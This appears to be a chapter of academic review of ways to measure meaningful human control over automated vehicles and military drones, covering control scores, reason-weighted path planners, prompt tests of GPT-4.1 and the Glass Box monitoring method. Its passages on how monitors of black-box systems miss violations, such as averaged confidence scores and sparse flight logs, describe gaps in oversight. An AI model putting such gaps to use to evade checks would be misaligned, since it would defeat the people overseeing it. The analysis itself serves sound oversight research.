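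The researchers acknowledge that they chose much of the model for convenience. They started from arbitrary but plausible settings and adjusted them until the model was stable. They say that adding tracking to tracing with equal weight was also arbitrary, and that no evidence supports or contradicts this choice. Many of the other formulas are similarly arbitrary, and the researchers invite others to replace them. They warn readers not to attach much importance to the absolute values.

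Even with equal weights, tracking can count for more than tracing, because it includes two reasons and can reach 2, while tracing can't exceed 1. If a designer added a third reason, such as a smooth ride, tracking could reach 3 and tracing would count for even less, without anyone having decided that it mattered less.

Calvert and Mecacci didn't compare their car with one that used another method, because they thought such a comparison wouldn't be valid. Without one, it is hard to tell what the control score contributed. A car that simply left an extra centimetre after every near miss might have improved just as much. Santoni de Sio and colleagues, a team that includes Calvert and Mecacci, later said the case had demonstrated that designers can apply meaningful human control quantitatively. The case shows that someone can write such a score and run a simulated car on it, but not that a higher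 score means more control.

### What the score measures

Part of the rise in the score would have happened even if the car's driving had never improved. Suppose a car passes every cyclist in the same way, with a safety score of 0.5, a time score of 0.6 and no bad encounters. With *h* = 1, its control score is 1.50 at the first encounter, 2.04 at the tenth and 2.10 at the two-hundredth. The whole increase comes from the knowledge formula, which counts encounters whether or not anyone or anything learned from them. The falling number of bad encounters is better evidence of improvement because it comes from what happened on the simulated street.

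The knowledge formula also counts the vehicle's experience when it should count a person's. The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand the system and their own responsibility for it. Calvert and Mecacci's diagram of tracing has one branch for knowledge and capacity and another for moral awareness, and it includes a driver's training and past experience under knowledge. In the simulation, however, they treat the driver and the vehicle as one unit, so *k* counts the vehicle's encounters. They leave out moral awareness by presuming that the driver or the designers know their role.

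That presumption leaves out the hardest part of the problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted designers to find out whether people are in practice able and motivated to do what the system requires of them, and whether they are well aware of their responsibility. Calvert and Mecacci's tracing score is closer to a record of how reliably the car overtakes. After 200 good encounters, a car would score almost 1 even if its passenger had never read the manual and believed that the manufacturer was responsible for everything, and it would score the same if she were asleep.

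A less obvious problem is that the tracking score measures how well two fixed wishes were satisfied, whereas tracking concerns what a system would do if the facts or the reasons were different. Suppose another car always overtakes three seconds after it reaches a cyclist, without using its sensors. If the cyclist happens to be near the kerb at that moment, this car could get the same tracking score as one that waited for a safe gap. The difference would appear only when the cyclist was in the way.

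The simulated car responds to the gap before it overtakes, but for the next 1.5 seconds it responds to nothing, even though a cyclist swaying into its path is a strong reason to brake. This is a clear failure of tracking, yet the bad encounter directly lowers capacity, which is part of tracing. Calvert and Mecacci also kept the driver's hurry and the importance of safety the same throughout, so they did not test how the car responds to a change in human reasons. They could have kept the cyclist's movements fixed, switched to a driver with plenty of time, and checked whether the car waited longer.

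### Adding conditions that are each necessary

Adding the tracking and tracing scores would be questionable even if both were measured perfectly, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to meet both conditions. A car that scores 2 for tracking and 0 for tracing gets a total of 2 for control, while a car that scores 1 for tracking and 0.8 for tracing gets 1.8. The first car ranks higher even though nobody understands it or accepts responsibility for it.

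Two alternatives are to multiply the scores or to take the lower one. The table uses invented scores for three cars, with each condition scored from 0 to 1.

| Car | Tracking | Tracing | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.3 |

The sum puts car A ahead of car B. The product and the minimum both put A last, as they should if each condition is necessary, but they rank B and C differently. Under the product, C's much better tracking outweighs its slightly worse tracing, while under the minimum only the weaker condition counts. The claim that both conditions are necessary rules out the sum but doesn't determine whether to use the product or the minimum.

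Elsewhere in the model, Calvert and Mecacci multiply knowledge by capacity because each is irrelevant without the other. A driver who can't move or give instructions gains nothing from knowing how to drive. Much the same seems true of tracking and tracing, which is a good argument against adding them. The rule for overtaking also multiplies tracing by safety, so the simulated car would never overtake with a tracing score of 0. The car's decisions therefore reflect the need for tracing better than its control score does.

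The sum might still be a rough way to see which of two versions of the same car is better overall, if both have reasonable scores on each condition. Calvert and Mecacci think measurements of meaningful human control make most sense as comparisons. The sum is misleading mainly when the score for one condition is close to zero, and in their simulation tracing would stay at 0.2 or more if at most half of the encounters were bad. A designer could also set a minimum for each condition and compare only the cars that meet both, though someone would have to justify the minimums.

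### The evaluation cascade table

Calvert and other members of the Delft team had already developed a method that treats weak points more strictly, the "evaluation cascade" of 2019. It is a table that scores the people in the chain of control on a six-point scale, from 0 to 5, and it covers only tracing. *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) breaks these systems down into components of the vehicle and the driver, which helps an evaluator trace the chain and decide whom to score.

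The table has four aspects:

- **A. Operational control:** how far a person or the software directly controls the vehicle.
- **B. Human involvement:** how far a person is involved in that control.
- **C. Ability:** how well a person can understand the system and use it.
- **D. Moral understanding:** how well a person understands their moral responsibility for the system.

For each aspect, the evaluator takes the highest score that anyone gets, because one capable person may be enough. The evaluator then works down the table and, at each step, keeps the lower of the new score and the result so far. The result after D is the final tracing score.

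The Delft team applied the table to a car that either a human or software can drive. The car scored 5 for operational control and 4 for human involvement, but only 2 each for ability and moral understanding, so its final score is 2 out of 5. Adding the scores would give a more favourable 13 out of 20, but under the cascade, a high score for operational control can't make up for people who don't understand the system or their responsibility for it.

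The final score is always the lowest of the four, so the order of the aspects affects only the intermediate scores. An investigator can use these to see where the score falls most sharply, which here is at ability, from 4 to 2.

### One driver and one designer

An evaluator who applies the cascade to the overtaking car can still miss a responsibility gap. Suppose the designer knows that the car can't abandon a manoeuvre once it has begun, but believes the terms and conditions make the driver responsible for everything. The driver accepts that she must answer for what her car does, but doesn't know that it behaves like this around cyclists. The scores below are invented.

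| Aspect | Software | Driver | Designer | Highest score | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B. Human involvement | – | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C. Ability | – | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D. Moral understanding | – | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The car gets 4 out of 5 because the designer supplies the ability and the driver supplies the moral understanding. But Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that at least one agent must have both, and neither the designer nor the driver does. The same was true of the programmers and commanders in the earlier weapon example.

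The evaluator can fix this by working down the table separately for each person and taking the highest result only at the end. The score of 5 for operational control applies to the whole car, so it is the same for both people. The driver's result is the lowest of 5, 3, 1 and 4, and the designer's is the lowest of 5, 4, 4 and 1. Both get 1, so the car gets 1 out of 5. Under the 2020 formula, the same car would have a tracing score of almost 1 out of 1 after 200 good encounters, because the formula includes neither the driver's ignorance nor the designer's attitude.

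The repaired table also shows which changes would improve the scores. If the company taught the driver how the car overtakes and her score for ability rose to 3, the car's score would rise to 3. Teaching the designer even more about the software wouldn't change the car's score. To improve the designer's result, the company would have to address his view of his own responsibility.

*How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which nobody has enough ability. Three trucks drive close together in a platoon, and software makes the second and third follow the first. The first driver wrongly expects his truck to change lanes before some roadworks, then grabs the wheel and swerves. The manoeuvre is too sharp for the second truck's software, which asks its driver to take over when the truck is 30 metres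 from the roadworks. At 20 metres a second, the driver has 1.5 seconds, which isn't enough, and the truck crashes.

Calvert and colleagues conclude that someone or something was in operational control throughout, but meaningful human control was missing. The first driver misunderstood the system, the following drivers couldn't take over in time, and the designers had built it for conditions the trucks were no longer in. An evaluator would probably give the platoon a high score for operational control and a low one for ability. The low score would have been justified even before the crash, because the drivers were already unable to take over in time while the trucks were driving normally.

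### Who gives the scores

The scores depend on the evaluator's judgement. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, discussed the cascade with five experts for about an hour and a half. Most considered it a valuable tool, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. Some thought it missed aspects of tracing and needed adapting to each setting. All five had published on meaningful human control, so their approval is stronger evidence that alternatives are lacking than that the table is accurate.

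The experts also opposed setting a pass mark because they thought subjective scores couldn't support one. They thought designers should aim for the highest score they can get. This is sensible advice for improving a robot, but it doesn't help an authority decide whether to allow one into a burning building.

Verhagen and colleagues preferred to look at all the scores instead of only the last. In their example, two people supervise a firefighting robot. One is overloaded and scores 3, 3, 0 and 0, while the other is inexperienced and scores 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator has the lower final score but might be easier to help, because her only problem may be that the robot sends her too many messages for her to interact with it. The inexperienced operator may need to learn about both the robot and her own responsibility.

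To make the scores less subjective, Verhagen and colleagues propose pausing a simulated fire and asking the operator what the robot is doing and why. The share of correct answers would count toward the ability score. The researchers would also count how often the operator steps in when the robot fails to hand over a moral decision that the operator should make. These measures assess the operator, whereas the 2020 formula counts a vehicle's encounters.

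### What later models changed

In the 2020 model, Calvert and Mecacci chose the two reasons themselves and didn't ask drivers or cyclists how much each one mattered. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, argues that designers need a way to identify the relevant people and quantify the reasons behind their actions. Suryana also wants tracking to operate at every stage of a car's decisions, from perception and prediction to evaluation and control. Later planners, which choose a car's path based on human reasons, address this task. A car built this way would have to keep responding to the cyclist after it starts to overtake.

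## Rules that choose a vehicle's path by human reasons

The planner in a self-driving car is the software that works out a path for the next few seconds. Someone has to specify the relevant human reasons before the planner can take them into account. Suryana asked experts what those reasons are, and also worked with colleagues at Delft on two ways of building such reasons into a planner.

### Eighteen experts and a double yellow line

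Suryana's team invited 35 people who work on automated vehicles, and 18 agreed to an interview, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The experts first explained what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The team sorted their answers into 13 categories of reason, including safety, obeying the rules, efficiency, comfort, fairness and local custom. On local custom, one expert said that Dutch cyclists usually ride on unless a pedestrian clearly steps into the road, which people in California might consider wrong. All 13 categories had come up by the fourteenth interview, so the list is probably fairly complete for experts of this kind.

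The researchers also assigned the reasons to four levels based on the proximity scale, working separately at first. They agreed well on which reasons were moral, but little better than chance on which were strategic or operational, and they had to settle the differences by discussion. This complicates the rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketched, in which more distal reasons take priority, because a car can't apply it until somebody has decided how distal each reason is.

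The experts then considered a routine dilemma. A passenger has an important meeting, and the car is behind a cyclist who is riding at half the car's speed. Double yellow lines forbid crossing into the other lane, which is empty. When the team asked whose intentions should count most, 12 experts chose the cyclist, 5 chose the road policymaker and none chose the passenger. Ten ranked the passenger last. One refused to rank them, saying that legal and safety duties should settle the matter.

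Suryana derives three guidelines from the answers. The safety of the most vulnerable road users comes first. The car should normally obey the law, but may depart from it if everyone stays safe. Any departure should serve the public, not just the convenience of the people in the car.

Cyclists and passengers might rank things differently from the experts who answered for them, all but one of whom worked in the Netherlands, Britain or the United States. The question was also about what three people want, although Suryana says the study concerns normative reasons in Veluwenkamp's sense. The cyclist in the question wants the car to keep a safe distance, but several experts pointed out that a car trailing close behind makes a cyclist uncomfortable, which is a reason to pass.

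### A supervisor that asks for a new path

The first of the two methods leaves an existing planner in place and adds a supervisory layer that checks its work. At each time step, this software calculates how well the car's behaviour satisfies three people, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Policymaker:** 1 while the car is in its own lane, and e^(−0.2*x*) when it is *x* metres over the centre line.
- **Driver:** 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist, then e^(−0.2(*t* − 10)), where *t* is the time spent that close.
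- **Cyclist:** a distance score multiplied by a comfort score. The distance score is 1 beyond 8 metres and e^(−0.2(8 − *d*)) at a closer distance *d*. The comfort score is 1 until the car has followed within 8 metres for 5 seconds, then e^(−0.2(*t* − 5)).

In the dissertation's chapter on the supervisor, the cyclist's distance formula has a reversed sign, which would make the score rise above 1 as the car came closer. The version above follows the next chapter.

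If any score drops below 0.7, the planner must search for another path, and it may penalise the forbidden lane less than before. The supervisor also keeps checking during the manoeuvre, which Calvert and Mecacci's simulated car did not do.

In the simulation, the car without a supervisor stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist for about 11 seconds, then crossed the line to pass and reached its goal after 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dipped during the pass and then returned to 1.

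The driver's score triggered the overtaking. No expert had put the passenger first, and Suryana's guidelines rule out breaking the law just for the convenience of the people in the car. The cyclist's comfort had also been falling, which could count in favour of overtaking, but the supervisor doesn't compare it with the driver's score, and its designers had already decided that the lane rule would be relaxed. Lowering the penalty for using the forbidden lane would be an odd response if the alarm had gone off because the car was too far over the line.

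The cut-off of 0.7 is also much stricter for some reasons than for others. The policymaker's score stays above 0.7 until the car is about 1.8 metres over a line it is legally forbidden to cross. The cyclist's distance score falls below 0.7 when the car is closer than 6.2 metres, which is hard to avoid when passing on a two-lane road.

### Scoring whole paths

A supervisor of this kind can signal that a path has become unsatisfactory, but it has no way to choose between alternatives. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, supply a method for choosing:

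1. Score a path on each reason at every time step, from 0 to 1, and average the scores over the whole path.
2. Combine each person's reasons into one score, using weights that add up to 1.
3. Combine the people's scores, again using weights that add up to 1.
4. Multiply the result by a "balance function", and choose the path with the highest total.

For three people, the total is:

total = *B* × (*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃)

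Here *S* is a person's score for the path, *w* is that person's weight and *B* is the balance function. The table shows the bracketed sum, before multiplication by *B*, for three paths with invented scores under three sets of weights.

| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Equal weights | Cyclist 60%, others 20% | Policymaker 60%, others 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.50 | **0.74** |
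| Narrow pass | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | **0.70** | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Wide pass | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.67 | **0.68** | 0.60 |

Each set of weights selects a different path, and a small change in the weights can be enough to switch it. If the policymaker and driver share the remaining weight equally, the narrow pass is selected when the cyclist has 42 per cent of the weight and the wide pass when the cyclist has 43 per cent.

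The purpose of the balance function is to discourage designers from ignoring anyone. With three people and equal weights as the ideal, it is:

*B* = (1 − *D* / 0.577) × 3 × the smallest weight

*D* is the root mean square difference between the actual weights and one third. Equal weights give a *B* of 1. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, *D* is about 0.189 and *B* is about 0.40. The paper reports 0.487 for these weights, which is the value of *B* without the division by 0.577.

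A more serious problem is that *B* depends only on the weights. Once a designer has set them, *B* multiplies every path's score by the same number, so it can't change which path ranks first. In the column that favours the cyclist, the scores fall to 0.20, 0.25 and 0.27, and the wide pass still ranks first. If someone's weight is zero, every path scores zero and the planner has no basis for choosing. A weight of 0.01 avoids this but leaves that person with almost no influence. Suryana and colleagues suggest that designers who want a stricter car may sometimes have to change the balance function as well as the weights, but with this formula only changing the weights would make a difference.

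In one simulation, a cyclist rides at 5 kilometres an hour on a two-lane road with no oncoming traffic. The car can follow the cyclist or pass with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, the small-gap pass scored highest and following scored lowest. Giving the cyclist much more weight favoured the large gap, and giving the policymaker much more weight favoured following.

The pass selected in the simulation left the cyclist the least room, although most of the experts had put the cyclist first. The simulation started from equal weights instead of using the experts' ranking. Suryana's dissertation nevertheless concludes that the safety of vulnerable road users consistently received the highest weight. In an earlier chapter, Suryana acknowledges that nobody has yet built the experts' priorities into a planner of this kind.

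A weighted sum may be the wrong way to combine these reasons. Twelve first places out of 17 don't translate into a weight of 60 per cent, or any other figure. The experts also treated safety as a condition for overtaking, whereas in a weighted sum a large enough gain for the driver can make up for a loss of safety for the cyclist. Averaging over time adds to the problem, because half a second with a safety score of 0 lowers the average for a 20-second path by only 0.025. A designer could instead discard every path that is unsafe for the cyclist at any moment and score the rest.

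### Full marks for hanging back

A planner like this tracks the reasons on its list, as the formulas define them. Suppose the planner uses the supervisor's limits and the car stays 13 metres behind the cyclist for an hour. The car never crosses the line, so the policymaker's score is 1. It is more than 8 metres from the cyclist, so the cyclist's score is 1. It is also more than 12 metres away, so the driver's 10 seconds of patience never start counting down, and the driver's score is 1. No overtaking path can score higher, whatever the weights, and the passenger misses the meeting. The delay doesn't lower the driver's score because the formula measures close following, which often accompanies delay but doesn't in this case.

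The formulas also assume that everyone is equally patient. A passenger on a sightseeing trip might be happy to stay behind the cyclist for ten minutes, but the planner would choose the same path as for someone late for work, because it responds to the scene and to the wishes of an assumed driver. To track the actual passenger's reasons, it would need information about them.

Researchers could check the list against judgements that weren't used to make it. They could show cyclists, passengers and traffic officials several paths in a new situation, without the scores, and compare their preferences with the planner's choice. Regular disagreement would suggest a missing reason, a bad formula or a wrong weight, and interviews might reveal which.

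Such a study could show what weights people would accept, but it couldn't prove that a cyclist's comfort ought to count for twice as much as a lane rule. The researchers had to decide that in the simulation, and the manufacturer or a regulator would probably have to decide it for a car on sale.

### Giving a language model reasons

An engineer can look up how much weight a planner built from formulas gives to a factor such as a cyclist's comfort. Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and answers in words. Nobody can look up that weight in such a model, so a tester has to change the input and see whether the answer changes. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) did this in *CARE-Drive* with GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, "mini" and "nano". They left out newer models because of cost and access, so their figures may not hold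 for current ones.

Each model received a picture from a driving simulator and a written description of the scene. The car had been behind a cyclist for 24 seconds on a road where overtaking was illegal, and the other lane was empty. The model had to choose whether to overtake or stay behind. In some runs, the prompt also contained the 13 categories of reasons from the expert interviews, with instructions to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the others against each other.

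All three models stayed behind in every run when the prompt left out the reasons. When it included them, GPT-4.1 overtook in 20 of 30 runs, GPT-4.1 mini in 15 and GPT-4.1 nano in none. GPT-4.1 overtook in all 30 runs when the prompt also told it to reason step by step, or to work through the two options as separate branches.

The added text clearly changed the decision, but it isn't clear that the reasons caused the change. The text included an instruction to weigh legality against other considerations, so it may have worked mainly by permitting the model to break the rule. The researchers always supplied all 13 reasons together, so they couldn't tell which ones mattered. They could have removed one reason at a time, or put legality first and checked whether the model went back to following.

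They next tested GPT-4.1 in other scenes and varied how much it could write. The table shows how often the model overtook when it had the reasons and worked through the two options as branches.

| Scene | No limit on the explanation | A few sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Other lane empty, nobody behind | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming vehicle, 8.5 seconds from collision | 93% | 0% |
| Other lane empty, vehicle behind | 40% | 3% |

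With no limit on its explanation, the model overtook more often when a vehicle was coming towards it than when the lane was empty. Suryana and colleagues nevertheless count the 93 per cent overtaking rate as strong agreement with the experts. This is partly why they chose the branching prompt over the step-by-step one, which led to overtaking in only 30 per cent of runs. But the experts had judged a scene with an empty lane, and some said that overtaking was acceptable only because it was empty. They hadn't recommended overtaking with a vehicle approaching, though it may have been safe, since human drivers often pass cyclists with less than 8.5 seconds to spare.

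Even for the empty lane, experts' support for overtaking is weaker than *CARE-Drive* suggests. The paper refers to a clear majority in favour. Suryana's dissertation cites six experts who said the car should overtake and one, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, who said it should follow. Most of the other experts only predicted what would happen.

### Which facts moved the model

For the main test, the researchers kept the reasons and the picture of the oncoming vehicle the same and changed facts in the written description. They varied five values for time to collision, three following times, whether there was a vehicle behind, whether a passenger was in a hurry, and whether the explanation was long or short. They ran each of the 120 possible combinations 30 times.

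They then estimated how much each change affected the odds of overtaking, meaning the chance that the model overtakes divided by the chance that it doesn't. The starting case has a time to collision of 1.7 seconds, a following time of 12 seconds, no vehicle behind, no hurry and no limit on the explanation. In that case the predicted chance of overtaking is 12.4 per cent, so the odds are about 0.14.

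| Change in the prompt | Odds multiplied by | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision rises to 8.5 seconds | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| There is a vehicle behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| The passenger is in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| Following time rises to 24 seconds | 0.95 (no clear effect) | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.015 | 0.2% |

The model responded to the time to collision as one would hope, since a larger safety margin makes overtaking more acceptable. The passenger's hurry had the opposite effect to the one the researchers expected. Perhaps it worked as a warning against haste, but the experiment can't show whether it did. A longer wait made no clear difference, even though waiting is tedious for the passenger and unpleasant for the cyclist, and was the reason the car with the supervisor overtook.

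A vehicle behind made overtaking more likely when another vehicle was approaching, but in the earlier test with an empty lane it cut the overtaking rate from 77 to 40 per cent. A good driver might also react differently in the two scenes, but it is hard to see why they would react in this way.

Asking for a short explanation had the largest effect, dividing the odds by about 66. The length of an explanation isn't a reason for or against overtaking, so a driver whose decision depended on it wouldn't seem very responsive to reasons.

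This is a practical problem because the model has to answer quickly. With no limit on the length of its explanation, GPT-4.1 took nearly 20 seconds to answer in the scene with the oncoming vehicle, where a collision was 8.5 seconds away. With the limit, it took under 6 seconds but almost never overtook, regardless of the description. The researchers used short explanations when they connected the model to a moving car in the simulator. The car passed the cyclist when the lane was empty and stayed behind when a vehicle was approaching, so the fast version can distinguish those two scenes. That run didn't test whether it responds to subtler differences.

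### From the prompt to the road

The picture was the same whether the text gave the time to collision as 1.7 or 8.5 seconds. The main test therefore shows that GPT-4.1 responds to a sentence about an oncoming vehicle, but not whether it would judge the gap correctly from a camera image. On a real road, either other software would have to measure the gap and write the sentence, or the model would have to judge the gap from the image. A tester could check whether the model uses the picture by moving the vehicle in it without changing the text, or by describing the lane as empty while the picture shows a lorry.

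*CARE-Drive* also only chooses between two options expressed in words. Other systems produce the car's path directly, along with an explanation, but the explanation seems to have little effect on the path. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the written reasoning from such models barely changed their planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered the scores a lot. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave driving models an explicit description of a changed situation. Their paths stayed closer to the one in the original recording than to the one the new situation called for, because the models relied mainly on the camera images and the car's recent movements. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, holds that reasoning has to improve the choice of path, not just provide a plausible explanation.

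Trusting the camera over the text is often sensible when the two disagree about a fact, such as whether a lorry is coming. But a camera pointed at the road can't show that the passenger is no longer in a hurry, or that the council changed the overtaking rule last week. If the car receives such information only as text, and the text has little influence on its path, the car may respond well to traffic but not to changes in people's reasons.

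## Simulated oversight of a military drone

People can write down limits on a machine's behaviour and check whether it kept to them, even if they can't see how it weighs reasons. *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024) applies this idea to weapons. Ilse Verdiesen is an officer in the Royal Netherlands Army, and Santoni de Sio co-supervised her dissertation. Her method covers a weapon's whole use, from the political mandate to the review afterwards, but the simulation she built with colleagues covers only the planning and debriefing of a flight by an unarmed surveillance drone.

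She adopts a Dutch definition under which no human can stop an autonomous weapon's attack after launch. Engineers and soldiers usually understand control as the power to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which nobody has over such a weapon. She therefore wants to add human oversight, meaning institutions and procedures that make people answer for how they used the weapon. Following the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, she describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain what happened, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences.

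Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account doesn't require direct power over the weapon either, as Verdiesen acknowledges. Verdiesen's main addition is the forum, to which a commander must explain what happened. Without one, a commander could still meet the tracing condition by understanding the weapon perfectly and accepting that others may blame her.

### Three layers and three phases

The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework is a grid with three layers. The technical layer contains the machine, the socio-technical layer the people who operate it, and the governance layer the institutions that supervise them. Each layer has a place for control before, during and after deployment. Verdiesen fills these places with the instruments that the Dutch armed forces use for conventional weapons:

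| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process | Evaluation for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement | Forward air controller, who directs the release of weapons | After-action report to prosecutors |
| Technical | Weapon control status | Guidance of some missiles | Battle damage assessment |

The layers depend on each other. The damage assessment feeds into the after-action report, which should feed into the evaluation for parliament. The evaluation often has no effect on the next mandate, perhaps because the Netherlands writes the evaluation while the UN or NATO writes the mandate.

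An autonomous weapon leaves two gaps in the middle column. Nobody can do the forward air controller's job, because the weapon chooses its own actions in pursuit of its goal, and no independent institution monitors the deployment. The targeting process continues, but the armed forces run it themselves, so a later inquiry has no outside record of what happened.

The first gap follows almost directly from the definition, since a weapon that no human can stop cannot be under ongoing human control. The elements adopted in Geneva also cover weapons with an abort button, where control depends on whether an operator could use the button in time. The missing institution is the more informative finding, because conventional weapons lack one too. Gaps in the rules for using autonomous weapons are also not unique to the Netherlands. Deveraux (2026) identifies the employment of lethal autonomous weapons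 as a gap in the policy of the US Department of War.

Verdiesen criticises other proposals, including Amoroso and Tamburrini's if-then rules, for disregarding the governance layer. The criticism seems unfair to Amoroso and Tamburrini, who make exceptions depend on agreement between states. However, they don't provide for an outside observer while a weapon is in use.

### The Glass Box

To fill both gaps, she proposes the Glass Box method, which Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) designed in *Governance by Glass-Box* for AI systems that outsiders can't inspect. The system stays a black box, and people build a transparent box of conditions around its inputs and outputs.

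The interpretation stage turns an abstract value into norms, and each norm into conditions that someone can check. The steps from value to norm have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Suppose a bank uses software to decide on mortgages. Granting every loan whose monthly payments are below 30 per cent of the customer's expected income might count as treating customers fairly. In the observation stage, a monitor compares the software's inputs and outputs with the conditions. If the software refuses a customer who expects to earn $5,000 a month and would pay $1,400, it has broken the norm. The monitor can detect this without access to the software's reasoning.

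Aler Tubella and colleagues want the bank to state its interpretation so that others can dispute it, and they don't insist that 30 per cent is the right figure. Using expected income over ten years, for example, would favour people with permanent jobs over temporary staff. A condition can also stop making sense when circumstances change. If the bank may charge at most 1.5 times the central bank's interest rate, it can charge 6 per cent when that rate is 4 per cent, but nothing when it is zero.

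Verdiesen extends the method to the people around the machine, so a missing safety check or authorisation also counts as a violation. She adds a review stage in which a forum questions those involved and passes its findings to whoever writes the norms for the next deployment.

### From lawfulness to a flight path

Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021), in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, give lawfulness as a value that matters for any drone flight. In their surveillance scenario, it leads to a checkable criterion as follows:

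1. The flight should be lawful.
2. Respecting the flight rules counts as lawful in this context.
3. On this mission, the drone's path must therefore not cross the restricted operating zone, an area it has to avoid.
4. Planners enter the zone's coordinates, and the drone must be able to plot its route by GPS.
5. After the flight, a person checks whether the path crossed the zone.
6. Any crossing goes into the debrief report, and planners can use it to change the next mission.

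The first two steps come from the researchers' general discussion, while the scenario starts from existing Dutch defence ministry norms. The drone must avoid the restricted zone, stay inside its area of operation and keep away from an electronic warfare threat, where an enemy can disrupt its signals.

In practice the criterion needs more detail. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres a second and records its position every ten seconds. Its recorded positions are 300 metres apart, so the drone could cut 200 metres across a corner of the zone without any of them falling inside it. The norm about electronic warfare is harder to check. If the drone strays too close to the threat, the enemy may jam or falsify its GPS signal, and the record that should show the mistake could be wrong.

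### What the simulation contained

Verdiesen and colleagues modelled the procedure with coloured Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens carrying data move between states as events occur. In the planning diagram, the planners first check that they have a map and suitable weather, then that they know the boundaries for all three norms. If a map or a boundary is missing, they go back and request it, and if the weather is bad, they replan the mission. The remaining steps are to calculate a path, get approval, request a drone and fly.

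The debriefing diagram has two parallel branches. One checks the three norms, and the other compares the drone's actual path with the planned one. If the drone crossed the restricted zone or left its planned path, this goes into the debrief report.

These violations were possible branches in a diagram, and no monitor detected them in flight data. The researchers report neither a number of runs nor a rate of missed violations, and they leave a person to evaluate the flight path. The simulation therefore shows that the checks can form a workable sequence, but not that a person carrying them out would notice a crossing.

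Verdiesen describes but did not carry out a stronger test, in which software works out every state that such a diagram can reach. The test could show, for instance, whether a drone could ever take off without approval, or whether a violation could disappear before the debrief report.

The simulation also leaves both gaps in the middle column open. The researchers assume that nobody can contact the drone in flight, so every check happens before take-off or after landing. Checks after landing could help an inquiry, especially if an independent body kept the flight record. But a munition that dives at its target doesn't land, and a later check can't help its victims. The team chose an unarmed drone because some members were uncomfortable working on a weapon.

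### An average that hid one person

An invented case in the dissertation does involve a weapon. An armed drone is protecting soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives, and it detects three people behind a rock, aiming weapons at them. The drone uses facial recognition to identify the three as members of an enemy group with 99 per cent confidence, the required level, and attacks. Investigators later discover that the figure was an average:

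(100 + 100 + 97) / 3 = 99

The software had fallen short of the required confidence for one of the three. A monitor that checked only the average would have found no violation. In a group of ten, the average would still be 99 if nine people scored 100 and the tenth scored 90. Whoever set the norm presumably meant it to apply to each person attacked, but the criterion didn't require this.

In the example, an outside auditing committee traces the error to the technical requirements, and the requirements change. A weapon review committee then assesses the modified drone before anyone uses it again. Some states already have such committees because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires them to review new weapons. Verdiesen notes that few have a formal procedure and that practice varies, so she recommends an international standard.

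The investigators could find the error only because they had the individual scores. If the drone had stored just the average, the attack would have looked compliant to them too.

### Twelve experts and six options

The norms in the simulation came from the defence ministry, but Verdiesen also studied which values experts consider important. She presented the road-clearing scenario to 14 people from the defence ministry, research, industry, policy and an NGO, 12 of whom gave usable answers. They ranked the drone's possible actions, held an online discussion of the values at stake, and ranked the actions again.

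Both before and after the discussion, the group preferred a drone that only warned the soldiers, followed by one that asked permission to attack. The only change in the order concerned two drones that attacked automatically. At first, the experts found it more acceptable for the drone to attack after recognising weapons than after also identifying the people by their faces, but after the discussion they preferred the version with facial recognition. The sixth option, that none of the others was acceptable, came last both times.

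Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changes which options people find acceptable. That may be true, but the change was small, most participants said they had not intended to change their rankings, and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion. A more informative result was that military participants thought the 99 per cent figure made the system more reliable, while an expert in computer vision considered it too uncertain. If either had set the threshold alone, the other might have objected to it.

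She did not turn the values from this study into norms for the simulation. She is convinced that this can be done, but says researchers still have to find out to what extent. This is probably the hardest part of the method, because "proportionality", one of the values the experts selected, is harder to turn into a checkable condition than "stay out of this zone", which is already close to one.

### What a clean debrief can establish

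Verdiesen says she did not have time to validate the framework or the simulation. Experts commented on the framework, and journals published parts of the work, but nobody tested either in a structured study. Both cover only one tactical case, and she expects operational or strategic settings could raise other problems. The 2021 paper's statement that such a process can "guarantee human oversight" is therefore too strong.

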